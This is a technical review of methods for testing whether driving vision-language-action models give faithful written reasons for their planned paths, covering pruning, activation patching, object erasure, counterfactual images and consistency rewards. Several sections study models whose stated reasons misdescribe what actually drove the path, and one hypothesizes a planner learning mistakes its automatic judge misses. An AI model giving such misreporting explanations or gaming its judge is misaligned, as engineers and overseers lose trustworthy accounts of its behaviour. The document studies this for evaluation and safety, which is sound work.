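Kim and colleagues also removed the units that ranked lowest for one or both purposes, shrinking the whole model by 24%. The path error below is the average distance between the human driver's path and the best of six planned paths for each scene. The last column shows the share of questions about driving scenes the model answered correctly.

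| Units kept | Path error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.842 m | 73.2% |
| Most important for writing | 1.584 m | 30.2% |
| Most important for the path | 1.008 m | 37.0% |
| Important for either | 0.950 m | 68.8% |

A model that always answered "yes" would get 37.6% of the questions right. The version pruned for the path alone did no better than that, yet its path error was only 0.166 metres higher than the full model's. So a model can lose most of its ability to answer questions about a street and still plan a fairly good path.

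When Kim and colleagues pruned 30% of the model, the path error was 2.822 metres if they pruned for the path alone and 1.237 metres if they pruned for both the path and the reasoning. They suggest that the path got worse because the model had to plan from its own damaged reasoning. This would be evidence that the text matters for the path, but pruning also damages image processing, so the lost text may not be the cause.

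#### ORION's planning token

In *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token*, Babu, Coors and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model whose whole plan passes through a single token. Kim and colleagues identify the model as ORION. Babu and colleagues tried to read the plan from this token after each of the language model's 32 layers.

They found planning information already present after the first layer, though not yet in the form that the planner uses. Removing 8 of the 32 layers increased error by only about 5%. After one layer, a network has had little chance to combine words into the meaning of a sentence, so the early presence of planning information fits the finding that shuffled words affect ORION's path as much as readable ones. However, the planner doesn't necessarily use the information that a researcher can read from a token.

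#### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces one internal value of a network with a value from another input, or with an average, and measures how the output changes. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies it to driving networks. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states into features that people may be able to interpret, then sets one feature at a time to its average and measures the effect on each planning output. This tests which features affect the plan, but not whether a written reason does.

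*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes similar features in a single-camera planner that also gives no written reasons. The researchers edited objects in the images to see which features responded, then changed those features to see whether the planned driving changed. The effects of the two interventions were in the same direction but matched only moderately, and some features that responded to the image edits had no clear effect on braking.

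None of these studies patches the states of a written reason in a VLA. A simpler method, attention blocking, prevents the path decoder from using those states, but it removes the words together with any image information stored with them. Patching can separate the two. A researcher could run Alpamayo twice with the same sentence, "stop for the pedestrian", once with a pedestrian 10 metres away and once with a pedestrian 30 metres away, then copy the sentence's stored states from the first run into the second, leaving the image states unchanged. If the car then planned to stop earlier, the copied states would be giving the path decoder information about distance that the sentence doesn't mention.

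## What happens when the named object is removed from the scene?

The explanation "stopping for the pedestrian" can name the right cause even if the words had no effect on the car's path. To check whether it does, a tester has to erase the pedestrian from the camera images, run the model again, and compare the new action and reason with the old ones. Erasing is meant to change only one object, so it is easier to tell what caused a difference than with blurring, which disturbs the whole image.

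| Action without the pedestrian | Reason without the pedestrian | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives on | No longer names a pedestrian | The pedestrian was necessary for both the stop and the reason |
| The car drives on | Still names a pedestrian | The pedestrian was necessary for the stop, but the model gives this reason without one |
| The car still stops | No longer names a pedestrian | The pedestrian affected the reason but was not necessary for the stop |
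| The car still stops | Still names a pedestrian | The eraser left traces, or both outputs depend on something else |

The first result is the best possible outcome for an explanation in this test, although separate parts of the network could still have produced the stop and the reason. The action also has to change in a way that fits the explanation. If the car swerves when the pedestrian is removed, the pedestrian had some effect on the path, but the test hasn't confirmed "stopping for the pedestrian".

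### Removing each road user in turn

A tester can also remove objects to find a reason when none has been stated. Li, Chan and Chen (2020) did this in *Who Make Drivers Stop?* with a network that outputs scores for "go" and "stop". When the network output "stop", they removed one vehicle or pedestrian at a time and named as the reason the one whose removal gave the highest "go" score.

The network receives three video frames covering about a second. It computes features for the whole image and for each road user, then joins the average of the road users' features to the whole-image features. To remove a pedestrian, Li and colleagues therefore both drop the pedestrian's features from the average and mask the pedestrian's pixels, so that the image layers fill the gap from its surroundings.

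Suppose the "go" score is 0.10 with every object present, 0.85 without the pedestrian and 0.15 without a parked car. The method names the pedestrian because that removal raises the score most. Unlike a reason from a separate output layer, this explanation is based on how the network's output changes when an object is removed. But the method names an object even when no removal changes the decision. If 0.15 were the highest score after any removal, it would name the parked car, even though the network would still stop without it. A stricter version would name an object only if removing it raised the score above 0.5, where the decision changes.

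Li and colleagues tested the method on Honda's driving recordings, in which annotators had marked the road user responsible for some of the stops and swerves. The method's choice counts as correct if its box overlaps the annotator's box by enough to meet a threshold. The scores below are percentages, averaged over ten thresholds.

| How the object was chosen | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
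|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Predicted driver gaze | 16.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Attention to objects | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Attention to pixels, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removing each road user | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

The average gain over the next-best method, an adaptation of Kim and Canny's masking test, is 7.5 points, but it comes mostly from congestion. For crossing vehicles, the gain is only 1.1 points.

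Much of the method's success depends on how Li and colleagues trained the network. In clips where the driver kept going, they removed a random road user and kept the label "go", on the assumption that the driver would have gone anyway. Without this training, the method scored 34.4 for crossing vehicles, 18.9 for crossing pedestrians and 24.7 for parked vehicles, all below the masking test's scores. The network may also have learned to treat the mask itself as a sign to go, because every training clip with a masked road user had the label "go".

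The scores measure agreement with annotators, because Li and colleagues wanted to find what influences human drivers. An object the annotators didn't choose may still be the one that most affected the network. In one clip, the driver was about to turn right and stopped for a car, but the method chose a white pickup truck. Li and colleagues count this as a failure and attribute it to a wrong prediction of where the driver was going. An engineer debugging the network would still want to know that removing the pickup had the largest effect.

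The method removes only vehicles and pedestrians, so it can't identify a red light as the reason for a stop. The recordings include stops for signs and red lights, but Li and colleagues left those stops out of the test. Their follow-up, *DROID* (2021), redesigned the driving model but still trained it only on the driver's responses, without labels for the objects responsible.

### Searching for the smallest change that flips the action

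Removing an object tests whether its presence matters, but not which of its properties matter. Counterfactual image methods search for a small change to the scene, such as a different colour of light, that changes the network's action. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki et al., 2022) applied this idea to a network trained on BDD-OIA to predict whether the car can move forward.

They used an image generator that takes a map of the scene and a set of codes for appearance. The map fixes where the road, cars and traffic lights are, and each class of object has its own code. The search changes the codes to minimise

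$$L\bigl(M(G(S,z)),\,y\bigr) + \lambda \sum_c \lVert z_c - z^0_c \rVert^2.$$

Here *S* is the map, *z* the set of codes, *G* the generator, *M* the driving network and *y* the opposite action. The first term is small when the network outputs *y* for the generated image. The second term keeps each code $z_c$ close to its original value $z^0_c$, so the scene changes as little as possible.

In one image, the search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, and the action changed from "stop" to "move forward". Jacob and colleagues point out that both changes may not have been necessary. When they allowed only the traffic light to change, the action still changed to "move forward", even though a stopped car was blocking the way. So the red light was necessary for the stop, and the stopped car alone was not enough. "Stopping because the light is red" would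 be a faithful explanation of this decision, and it would also reveal a dangerous fault.

Letting only the buildings change revealed another fault. Green gleams on the facades could make the network output "move forward", and red gleams could make it output "stop". The network had evidently learned to respond to these colours even where there is no traffic signal. The images were selected, so they don't show how often buildings affect the action in ordinary traffic.

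#### Moving objects as well as recolouring them

STEEX can't move or remove an object, because the map stays fixed. It also tends to change all cars together, because they share one code. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that builds a street from 40 "blobs", each with its own position, shape and appearance. The search can move a blob, change its appearance, or make an object appear or disappear. The user can restrict the search to one object.

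In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the network did not output "stop". In the search, the output changed to "stop" when that car was closer and its brake lights were clearer. Adding brake lights to another vehicle also changed the output to "stop", a result that Zemni and colleagues call unexpected and worth investigating.

The researchers then tested whether counterfactual images help people find a fault. They trained a network to predict whether the car could turn right, and planted a fault by making it react to cars on either side of the road. Forty people studied examples of its decisions, and half of them also saw the counterfactual images. Those who had seen these images then predicted the network's output on new images correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others. When asked what they had understood about the network, 13 of the 20 people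 who had seen the counterfactual images mentioned the left side, and the other seven missed the fault. Nobody in the group without counterfactual images mentioned the left side.

#### What a successful search means

The search can find a change that alters the network's decision without identifying why the network made the original one. If a green gleam on a wall changes "stop" to "move forward", that doesn't mean the network stopped because the wall wasn't green. To check the explanation "red light", a tester has to restrict the search to the light, as Jacob and colleagues did.

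Searches of this kind can also find changes that mean nothing to a person. Browne and Swift point out in *Semantics and explanation* (2020) that counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a network. STEEX and OCTET reduce this risk by considering only images that their generators can produce. But a generator may not reproduce a busy street exactly, so a tester must first check that the network chooses the same action for the reproduction as for the original.

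*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes a later method that flipped the decision in 81.8% of driving scenes, compared with 99.5% for STEEX. The later method also changed most of the image, which makes it hard to tell which object mattered. The paper concludes that scenes where several things together influence the decision need specially designed methods.

The networks in the STEEX and OCTET experiments predicted actions without giving reasons. The searches could therefore show what affected an action, but could not check a network's stated reason for it.

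### Erasing what a language-writing model names

Manalu and colleagues applied the removal test to AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which do give reasons. For each scene, they extracted the key object from the model's own text and checked that it was a single physical thing they could remove. The test therefore leaves out reasons such as "the road is clear". They used scenes from PhysicalAI-AV because most scenes in DriveLM had no suitable object.

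A named truck may appear in several cameras and in several frames from each camera. If the tester erases it only from the front image, the model can still detect it in another one. Manalu and colleagues therefore used a detector to find the object in each camera's images, outlined it, and tracked it through the remaining frames. They checked and corrected the outlines by hand.

Five people rated images edited by three candidate object-removal programs. They scored the images from one to five on realism, removal of the object, removal of its visual effects, and preservation of the rest of the scene. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, compared with 3.65 for RORem and 3.40 for DiffuEraser. It can also remove shadows, reflections and glare outside the object's outline. The final set contained 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

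Once the object was erased, none of the new texts described it as still present. This is encouraging because it shows the models don't just repeat stock reasons regardless of the images. However, the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. That path can't be a nudge both right and left, so at least one of the texts misdescribed it.

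Manalu and colleagues judged these cases by inspecting the texts and paths. They did not report the number of mismatches or the average distance that the paths moved after an erasure. The example shows that a text can change without a matching change in the path, but not how often this happens. A count for each model, with separate figures for stops and nudges, would be more useful to an engineer than further examples.

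### Two causes that are each enough

Suppose the light is red and a pedestrian is on the crossing. The model generates the explanation "stop for the pedestrian", but the car still stops after the tester erases the pedestrian. The table shows how three networks would behave in the four versions of this scene.

| Scene | Stops for either | Stops only for the light | Stops only for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
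| Red light and pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Red light, no pedestrian | Stop | Stop | Drive on |
| Green light and pedestrian | Stop | Drive on | Stop |
| Green light, no pedestrian | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |

When the tester erases the pedestrian but leaves the light red, the network that stops only for pedestrians drives on, while the other two still stop. To tell those two apart, the tester has to turn the light green and leave the pedestrian in place. The explanation is incomplete if the car still stops and unfaithful if it drives on.

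Human decisions raise the same problem. Li and colleagues describe a driver who stops behind another car at a red light. Annotators mark the car ahead as the cause, but the driver might well have stopped without it. This is one reason Li and colleagues did not remove the marked object from training clips and change the label to "go".

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two pedestrians blocking the car's path. A test that removes one pedestrian at a time would rate both as unimportant.

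Testing every combination of objects quickly becomes impractical. A scene with 15 objects has 105 pairs and 32,768 combinations, and each combination needs an edited image and at least one run of the model. A tester can start with the named object and the few others that would justify the same action. If the explanation for a stop names a cyclist, the others might be the signal, the car ahead and anyone on the crossing, which gives only 16 combinations. This shortcut works only if the network uses causes that a person would consider, so it would not reveal that a network stops for patches of red light on a wall.

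### Traces of the erased object

Manalu and colleagues excluded scenes where editing out an object left traces of it, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. A network that reacts to red light on the road could still brake for that glow, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the car hadn't affected the braking.

Removing an object can also affect the model's representation of other objects nearby. Li and colleagues' method gave high scores to every pedestrian in a group, as if removing any one of them would let the car go. They suspected that filling the gap left by one pedestrian had also weakened the features of those nearby. When they instead painted each pedestrian out of the image before running the network, the scores fell, as expected if the remaining pedestrians still blocked the road. The original high scores, which had seemed to solve the problem of several sufficient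 causes, were largely an effect of the removal method.

An object can still affect the planned path after it is erased from the images, because the car may have already reacted to it. Manalu and colleagues kept the record of recent motion unchanged. Suppose the car has braked at 2 m/s² for 1.6 seconds because of a pedestrian, slowing from 11.2 to 8 m/s. If the pedestrian is erased, the images show a clear road, but the motion record still shows a braking car. A model that continues the car's recent motion would keep slowing it down. Erasing the pedestrian would then leave the path unchanged, even though the pedestrian had influenced it through the earlier braking. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing a moment just before the car starts to react.

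The result also depends on what the erasing program puts in the object's place. To remove a truck, the program has to generate the piece of street behind it, and if it adds a parked car there, that car could itself influence the path.

Erasing an unimportant patch of road or wall about the size of the named object would show how much of the effect of removing the object could come from the editing itself.

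### Objects that matter but go unnamed

Even if removing the named object clearly changes the action, another object may have mattered more. A model might slow down a little for the pedestrian named in its explanation and much more for an unnamed van. To detect the van's effect, the tester has to remove the unnamed objects too.

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed every detected object, one at a time, from the front-camera images of 210 street scenes, which produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They ran Alpamayo 1 (also called Alpamayo-R1) on each pair, averaged its sampled paths for each image, and measured the distance between the two averages. They ranked the objects by their effect on the path but did not compare the ranking with the model's stated reasons.

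Cars had the largest effect in 78 scenes, people in 48, traffic lights in 41 and a tennis racket in one. Removing a red light moved the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. This is consistent with the model responding to the light's colour, but Panda and colleagues could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

When Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random seeds, the rankings changed a lot. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. The researchers take this as a sign that the model rarely relies on a single object. Random variation in Alpamayo's paths may also have changed the rankings, and it could be why the tennis racket ranked first.

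Larger objects also tended to have larger effects. The top-ranked object covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second 13,932. Panda and colleagues conclude that larger objects influence the path more, which is plausible because nearby vehicles look large. But erasing a larger object also means inventing more of the image. The model also received only a single still image, with the other cameras blanked, so the exact distances may differ in normal driving.

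Roelofs and colleagues tested models that predict a self-driving car's path from a list of road users, so they could remove a road user by deleting an entry, without having to edit an image and leave a gap in it. Five people first marked every road user who might influence the car in each scene. A road user counted as relevant if even one person marked it, yet on average only 13% of road users were marked.

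Deleting the road users whom none of the five people considered relevant should have made no difference, but it changed the models' prediction error by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original error. The error changed little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few. In one scene, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the car made. Part of the effect may come from emptying the street, because the model examined most closely reacted less when fewer road users were deleted. Still, a model's predicted path can depend on these road users, and an explanation that sounds sensible to a passenger would probably not mention them.

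Suppose a model's explanation for its path includes a pedestrian. Erasing the pedestrian moves the path by 0.8 metres, erasing an empty patch of pavement moves it by 0.7 metres, and erasing a van that isn't in the explanation moves it by 2.5 metres. The pedestrian's effect is hardly larger than the effect of editing empty pavement, so the 0.8 metres doesn't confirm the explanation, although it might seem to if it were the only result. The engineer should investigate the van because erasing it moved the path most.

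## Can a driving model be trained or built to give faithful reasons?

Most of the tests so far examined finished models. Developers can also try to tie the reason to the path while they build a model. They can reward the model in training when its text and path fit together, or design it so that a stated fact rules out some paths.

### Rewarding agreement

NVIDIA describes a reward for agreement in *Alpamayo-R1*. The model first learns from recorded driving and the reasons that annotators or other models wrote for it. This supervised training doesn't force its text and path to agree, so NVIDIA adds a stage of reinforcement learning. The model generates several texts and paths for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

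- Reasoning: a language model compares the text with the reference reason for the scene and gives it 0 to 5 points. Full marks require the same behaviour and the same causes.
- Consistency: a program translates the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the decision in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. A text without a recognisable decision also gets 0.
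- Path quality: the model loses points for distance from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky movement.

NVIDIA tested these rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Reasoning score | Consistency | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
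| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With all three | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When the model was trained with the reasoning reward alone, its texts came closer to the reference reasons but matched its own paths less often. The reference reasons explain what a human driver did, so a model that gets better at writing them without driving like the human will describe the human's reasons rather than its own.

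The consistency reward corrected this. In one example, the text called for stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating. Before the reinforcement learning, the car stopped halfway and never moved off. Afterwards, it completed the manoeuvre.

The text and the path can agree more often without the path being computed from the text. If the model writes "stop for the pedestrian" but plans to drive on, training can remove the mismatch by changing the path or by changing the text to "keep speed", and the consistency reward is the same either way. The other rewards favour stopping if the human driver stopped, but the model can get them by deriving the text and the path separately from the images. Training also raised consistency directly, so a separate test, such as editing the text to see whether the path changes, would be more convincing.

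The consistency reward also does not depend on which object the reason names. "Stop for the pedestrian" and "stop for the red light" earn the same reward for the same path. Only the reasoning reward depends on the object, because it compares the model's reason with the reference reason. NVIDIA's labelling rules give priority to the immediate cause, for example a stopped car ahead instead of the red light the whole queue is waiting for. This convention is sensible, but a model that learns it will name the car ahead even if its own path depends on the light.

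#### Which released models had this training

The gains in the table don't apply to Alpamayo 1, the model that most outside researchers have tested. This was NVIDIA's first release, with 10 billion parameters. Its published weights come from the supervised stage, and NVIDIA provided only code for the reinforcement learning. Researchers often call this model Alpamayo-R1, which is why they describe "Alpamayo-R1" as supervised only, although the paper of that name reports gains from reinforcement learning.

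NVIDIA (2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5, released on 19 March 2026, as "RL post-trained". That phrase doesn't specify the rewards, so Alpamayo 1.5 may not have received the same consistency reward as the small model. In the tests by Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's path responded more to edited decisions than Alpamayo-R1's did, but it didn't end on the stated side more often.

### Checking every step from the scene to the path

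A text can agree with the path and still describe a street that doesn't match the images. Foutter and colleagues therefore want to reward consistency at every step from the images to the path.

Foutter and colleagues first examined whether reinforcement learning improves the reasons along with the driving. They used two versions of Alpamayo, one with supervised training only and one with reinforcement learning as well. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned the better path.

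The version with reinforcement learning improved its sideways position most reliably when its text was better than the older version's. But it also improved when neither text fitted the scene and when the older text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between better text and better positioning inconclusive. Dividing 200 samples among several such cases leaves few in each, so the evaluation can't rule out a moderate link.

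#### The chain and its five checks

The model that Foutter and colleagues trained writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before it plans a path. In their ideal of a faithful model, each step depends only on the one before:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3).$$

Here *o* is what the model observes, $z_1$ the description, $z_2$ the justification, $z_3$ the manoeuvre and *a* the path. For example, the images show someone on a crossing, the description includes a pedestrian, the justification is that the pedestrian has priority, the manoeuvre is "yield, keep lane", and the path has the car brake.

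Taken literally, this chain would make a poor driver, because "yield, keep lane" doesn't contain the distance to the pedestrian. The trained model can still take that from the images. Foutter and colleagues use the chain to derive five checks: four compare neighbouring steps, and the fifth compares the path directly with the justification. If *R* is 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, the consistency of the whole output is

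$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v),$$

which is 1 only if all five checks pass.

They argue that a model that follows the chain exactly will always score 1 if the judge is perfect. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness, but they acknowledge that it is not sufficient.

The proof sketch assumes that each step also makes sense given the one before, which the chain doesn't guarantee. A network that mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic signal, and stops because of its own text "the light is red", would be faithful but fail the first check. A failed check on the description can therefore result from misrecognising the scene rather than from rationalization. A failed check on the path is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because the car isn't doing what the text calls for.

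#### Training with a critic

Foutter and colleagues couldn't have people check every output during training. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model from Google, label a set of texts and paths, and trained a smaller model called Pinocchio to reproduce its labels. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was between 78% and 94% on the five checks. During reinforcement learning, the driving model received a reward for accurate paths and for each check that Pinocchio considered likely to pass:

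$$-\mathrm{ADE} + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u,v).$$

ADE is the distance from the human driver's path, *c* is Pinocchio's probability that a check passes, and λ is the weight of that check.

The planners were trained on US roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The next table shows the percentage of outputs that Gemini judged to have passed each check. For the "reference reward", a language model compared each text with a reference reason, much as in NVIDIA's method.

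| Check | Supervised only | Path reward | Reference reward | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the scene | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Justification fits the description | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Path fits the manoeuvre | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
| Path fits the justification | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
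| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

Foutter and colleagues report that their method improves faithfulness by 4% over the reference reward and 18% over the path reward. Both figures are percentage-point differences in the last row. On US roads, the margin over the reference reward was 2.4 points. In Germany, the path error was 4.32 metres with Pinocchio and 4.17 metres with the path reward, so the extra consistency reduced accuracy only slightly.

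Rewarding only the path, not the text, raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 27.7% to 43.4%. One likely reason is that better paths resemble ordinary driving, which typical driving texts describe well. Consistency can therefore rise substantially without training aimed at linking the text to the path.

The first row also matters for object-based explanations, because Pinocchio's planner did worse there than the planner with the reference reward, and nearly a third of its descriptions didn't fit the scene. Pinocchio's texts are more likely to match what the car does, but less likely to describe the street correctly.

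#### The judge behind both the reward and the score

Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training examples and also scored the trained planners. If Gemini fails to detect a certain kind of mistake, Pinocchio may not learn to detect it either, and the planner would not be penalized for it.

Suppose half of the outputs from each of two planners are truly consistent, and Gemini accepts all of these. Gemini also accepts 10% of the first planner's inconsistent outputs, so that planner scores 55%. The second planner has learned to make mistakes that Gemini tends to miss, so Gemini accepts 20% of its inconsistent outputs, which gives it a score of 60%. The two planners are equally consistent, but the second scores five points higher, a larger gap than Pinocchio's margin over the reference reward.

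Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of four human annotators on 100 texts. Gemini agreed with the annotators' majority on 87% to 95% of the texts, depending on the check. This is good evidence that the labels were reasonable, but the texts were collected before any planner had trained against Pinocchio. People would have to judge outputs from the trained planners to show whether training had exploited Gemini's mistakes.

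The same concern applies to other automatic judges. NVIDIA suggests using its newer Alpamayo 2 Super both to evaluate driving models and to write reasons for recorded drives. A developer who used it for both could end up measuring how closely a new model imitates Alpamayo.

#### Sudden hazards in edited scenes

In a second experiment, Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to edit dangers such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 German scenes. They then used Gemini to judge whether the text and the path were each a proper response to the danger, and whether the path matched the reasoning in the text.

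| Planner | Text responded | Path responded | Matching response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Reference reward | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Path reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The claim that Pinocchio's planner was 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo 1.5 is based on a difference of two scenes, five of 66 (7.6%) versus three of 65 (4.6%).

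The result is also close to what chance would give. If the text and the path of Pinocchio's planner had responded independently, both would have responded in 0.182 × 0.318 = 5.8% of the scenes, or about four. The five matching responses are therefore little evidence that the two are connected. The planner's path responded to more hazards than any other planner's, which is useful in itself, but mostly without a matching reason in the text.

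### Learning from a planner whose reasons are known

The reasons used to train driving models usually come from an onlooker who guesses why a human driver braked. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead take them from rule-based planners, whose steps a program can record. They ran three planners in simulation and turned the record of each decision into text. They then trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to write this text and plan the car's path.

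In one scene, the car approaches a red light at 4.3 m/s. According to the text, the light is 11.6 metres away, and the car needs 12.9 metres and should brake at 0.28 m/s². The text continues in half-second steps until the car stops. These reasons are faithful to the rule-based planner because they come from the calculation that produced its path.

They also contain the distances and speeds that a sentence like "stop for the red light" leaves out. In the detailed version of this text, the speeds after the first three steps are 4.2, 3.8 and 3.2 m/s. Multiplying each by half a second gives 2.1, 1.9 and 1.6 metres, the distances the planned path covers in the next three steps, so a reader could reconstruct nearly the whole path from the text.

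Gao and colleagues trained models with no text, a short text or a detailed text. The ADE is the average distance from the rule-based planner's path over three seconds.

| Text | ADE, three cameras | ADE, eight cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 0.54 m |
| Short | 0.28 m | 0.27 m |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 0.26 m |

The text clearly helped the models reproduce the path. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is coupled to the path "by construction". This is true of the rule-based planner, but the neural network that learned from it also receives images and the car's recent motion. In the red-light scene, the car is already braking at about 1 m/s², so the network could use that motion to continue braking without using its own text.

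Gao and colleagues don't test whether editing a trained model's text changes its plan. The text contains numbers, so this would be easy to test. A tester could change the distance to the light from 11.6 to 20 metres, let the model continue the calculation, and check whether it plans a later stop.

The model also learns the limitations of the planners it learns from. Gao and colleagues scored the three planners from 0 to 1 in each type of scene and used the best one. The chosen planner scored 0.990 for waiting at a traffic light with no car in front, but 0.497 near a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The researchers discarded drives with collisions, but a recorded reason can still come from a planner that drives poorly.

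### Correcting the manoeuvre before planning the path

*Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lets the model revise its decision before it plans the path. The model first writes a list of manoeuvres with start and end times, such as keeping its speed for three seconds and then slowing down. It can then write a paragraph about what would go wrong if it followed this list, and then a corrected list.

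To create training examples, Peng and colleagues gave a larger model the driving model's list and the human driver's list, and asked it to explain why the human's was better. These explanations are thus rationalizations of a known answer. But the finished model writes its explanation before the corrected list, so the explanation can affect the list.

Their best evidence for a link between text and path comes from a test on a version without the correction step. When they replaced the model's list with the correct one and left the images unchanged, the average path error fell from 1.62 to 1.00 metres, and the error of the best of six paths fell from 0.84 to 0.48 metres.

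The improvement shows that the model's path depends on the list, so in this design "slow down" is part of the computation. It doesn't show how well the model would drive, because the correct list came from the human driver's future path and so contained information that no model would have on the road.

The reason for slowing down appears one step earlier, in the paragraph. If the paragraph mentions a pedestrian and the corrected list contains "wait", the model may still have based the correction on the images. A tester could remove the pedestrian from the paragraph, keep the images and see whether "wait" disappears from the corrected list.

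### Letting stated facts reject paths

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, separate from the planner, to list facts about the scene, including the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the positions of other road users. The planner, Drive-JEPA, proposes 32 paths and scores each one, and its weights are left unchanged.

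A program then checks each path against the facts. It rejects a path that

- leaves the free width of the road by more than 0.5 metres,
- comes within 0.5 metres of a road user,
- uses an oncoming lane,
- crosses the stop line at a red light, or
- goes more than 3 metres beyond the distance stated to be free.

If *S*(*F*) is the set of paths that the facts *F* allow, and $s_k$ is the planner's score for path *k*, the car takes

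$$\pi_F = \arg\max_{k \in S(F)} s_k.$$

If the facts rule out every path, the planner's original choice stands.

Suppose the planner scores a path through the junction 0.9 and a path that stops at the line 0.7. If the stated facts include a red light, the program rejects the first path and the car stops. The explanation "stopping because the light is red" is faithful by design, because the car would have driven on if the stated facts had included a green light instead.

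But if the planner's path already stops, the check changes nothing. The planner doesn't receive the list of facts, so its stop can't depend on the red light stated there. It may have stopped for the car ahead. The check changed the path in 1,221 of the 5,912 frames from navhard, a collection of difficult scenes. In the other 79%, an explanation based on the list could state a true fact, but that fact would not have caused the path through the check.

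#### Did the facts improve the driving?

Jain and colleagues used a driving score that combines safety, progress and comfort. The planner's first choice is often bad in difficult scenes, so changing the path might help even if the facts are irrelevant. To control for this, they switched to the planner's next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

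| Source of the facts | Score | Gain over no check | Margin over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts | 41.2 | – | – |
| Vision-language model | 43.6 | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Map and annotations | 45.6 | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The margin over the control is just small enough to be due to chance when the facts come from the model, but it is clear when exact facts come from the map and annotations. Exact facts can therefore improve the driving, but a car on the road doesn't have annotations of what other road users are doing.

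Jain and colleagues also gave the program facts from a different scene. The score was 3.5 points lower than with the right scene's facts, and about 1 point lower than with no check. This is good evidence that the content of the facts affects the path, because the program uses the wrong facts too.

Only 40% of the changes rested on a fact that the simulator confirmed. The rest had a traceable reason that may have been false, but because it is traceable, an auditor can compare the stated fact with the street. Further training made the model's facts more accurate on average, but the gain from the check fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Average accuracy can rise without any improvement in the few facts that affect a path, because the average includes many that never do.

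#### Giving the same facts to a neural network

Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to a learned component that chose among the planner's 32 paths and to a retrained version of the planner's final layers. The first scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, and the second scored 39.4 with them and 40.8 without. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the facts gave no detectable benefit.

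Removing the facts changed the first component's choice in more than a third of the frames, so it did use them. But its chosen path obeyed all the facts only about half of the time. A stated red light could affect its choice without making the car stop, so a test that measured only whether the facts had some influence would overstate how well the component followed them. Both components scored below the unchanged planner, and Jain and colleagues accept that a better design might make use of the facts.

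### Errors that pass from the reason to the road

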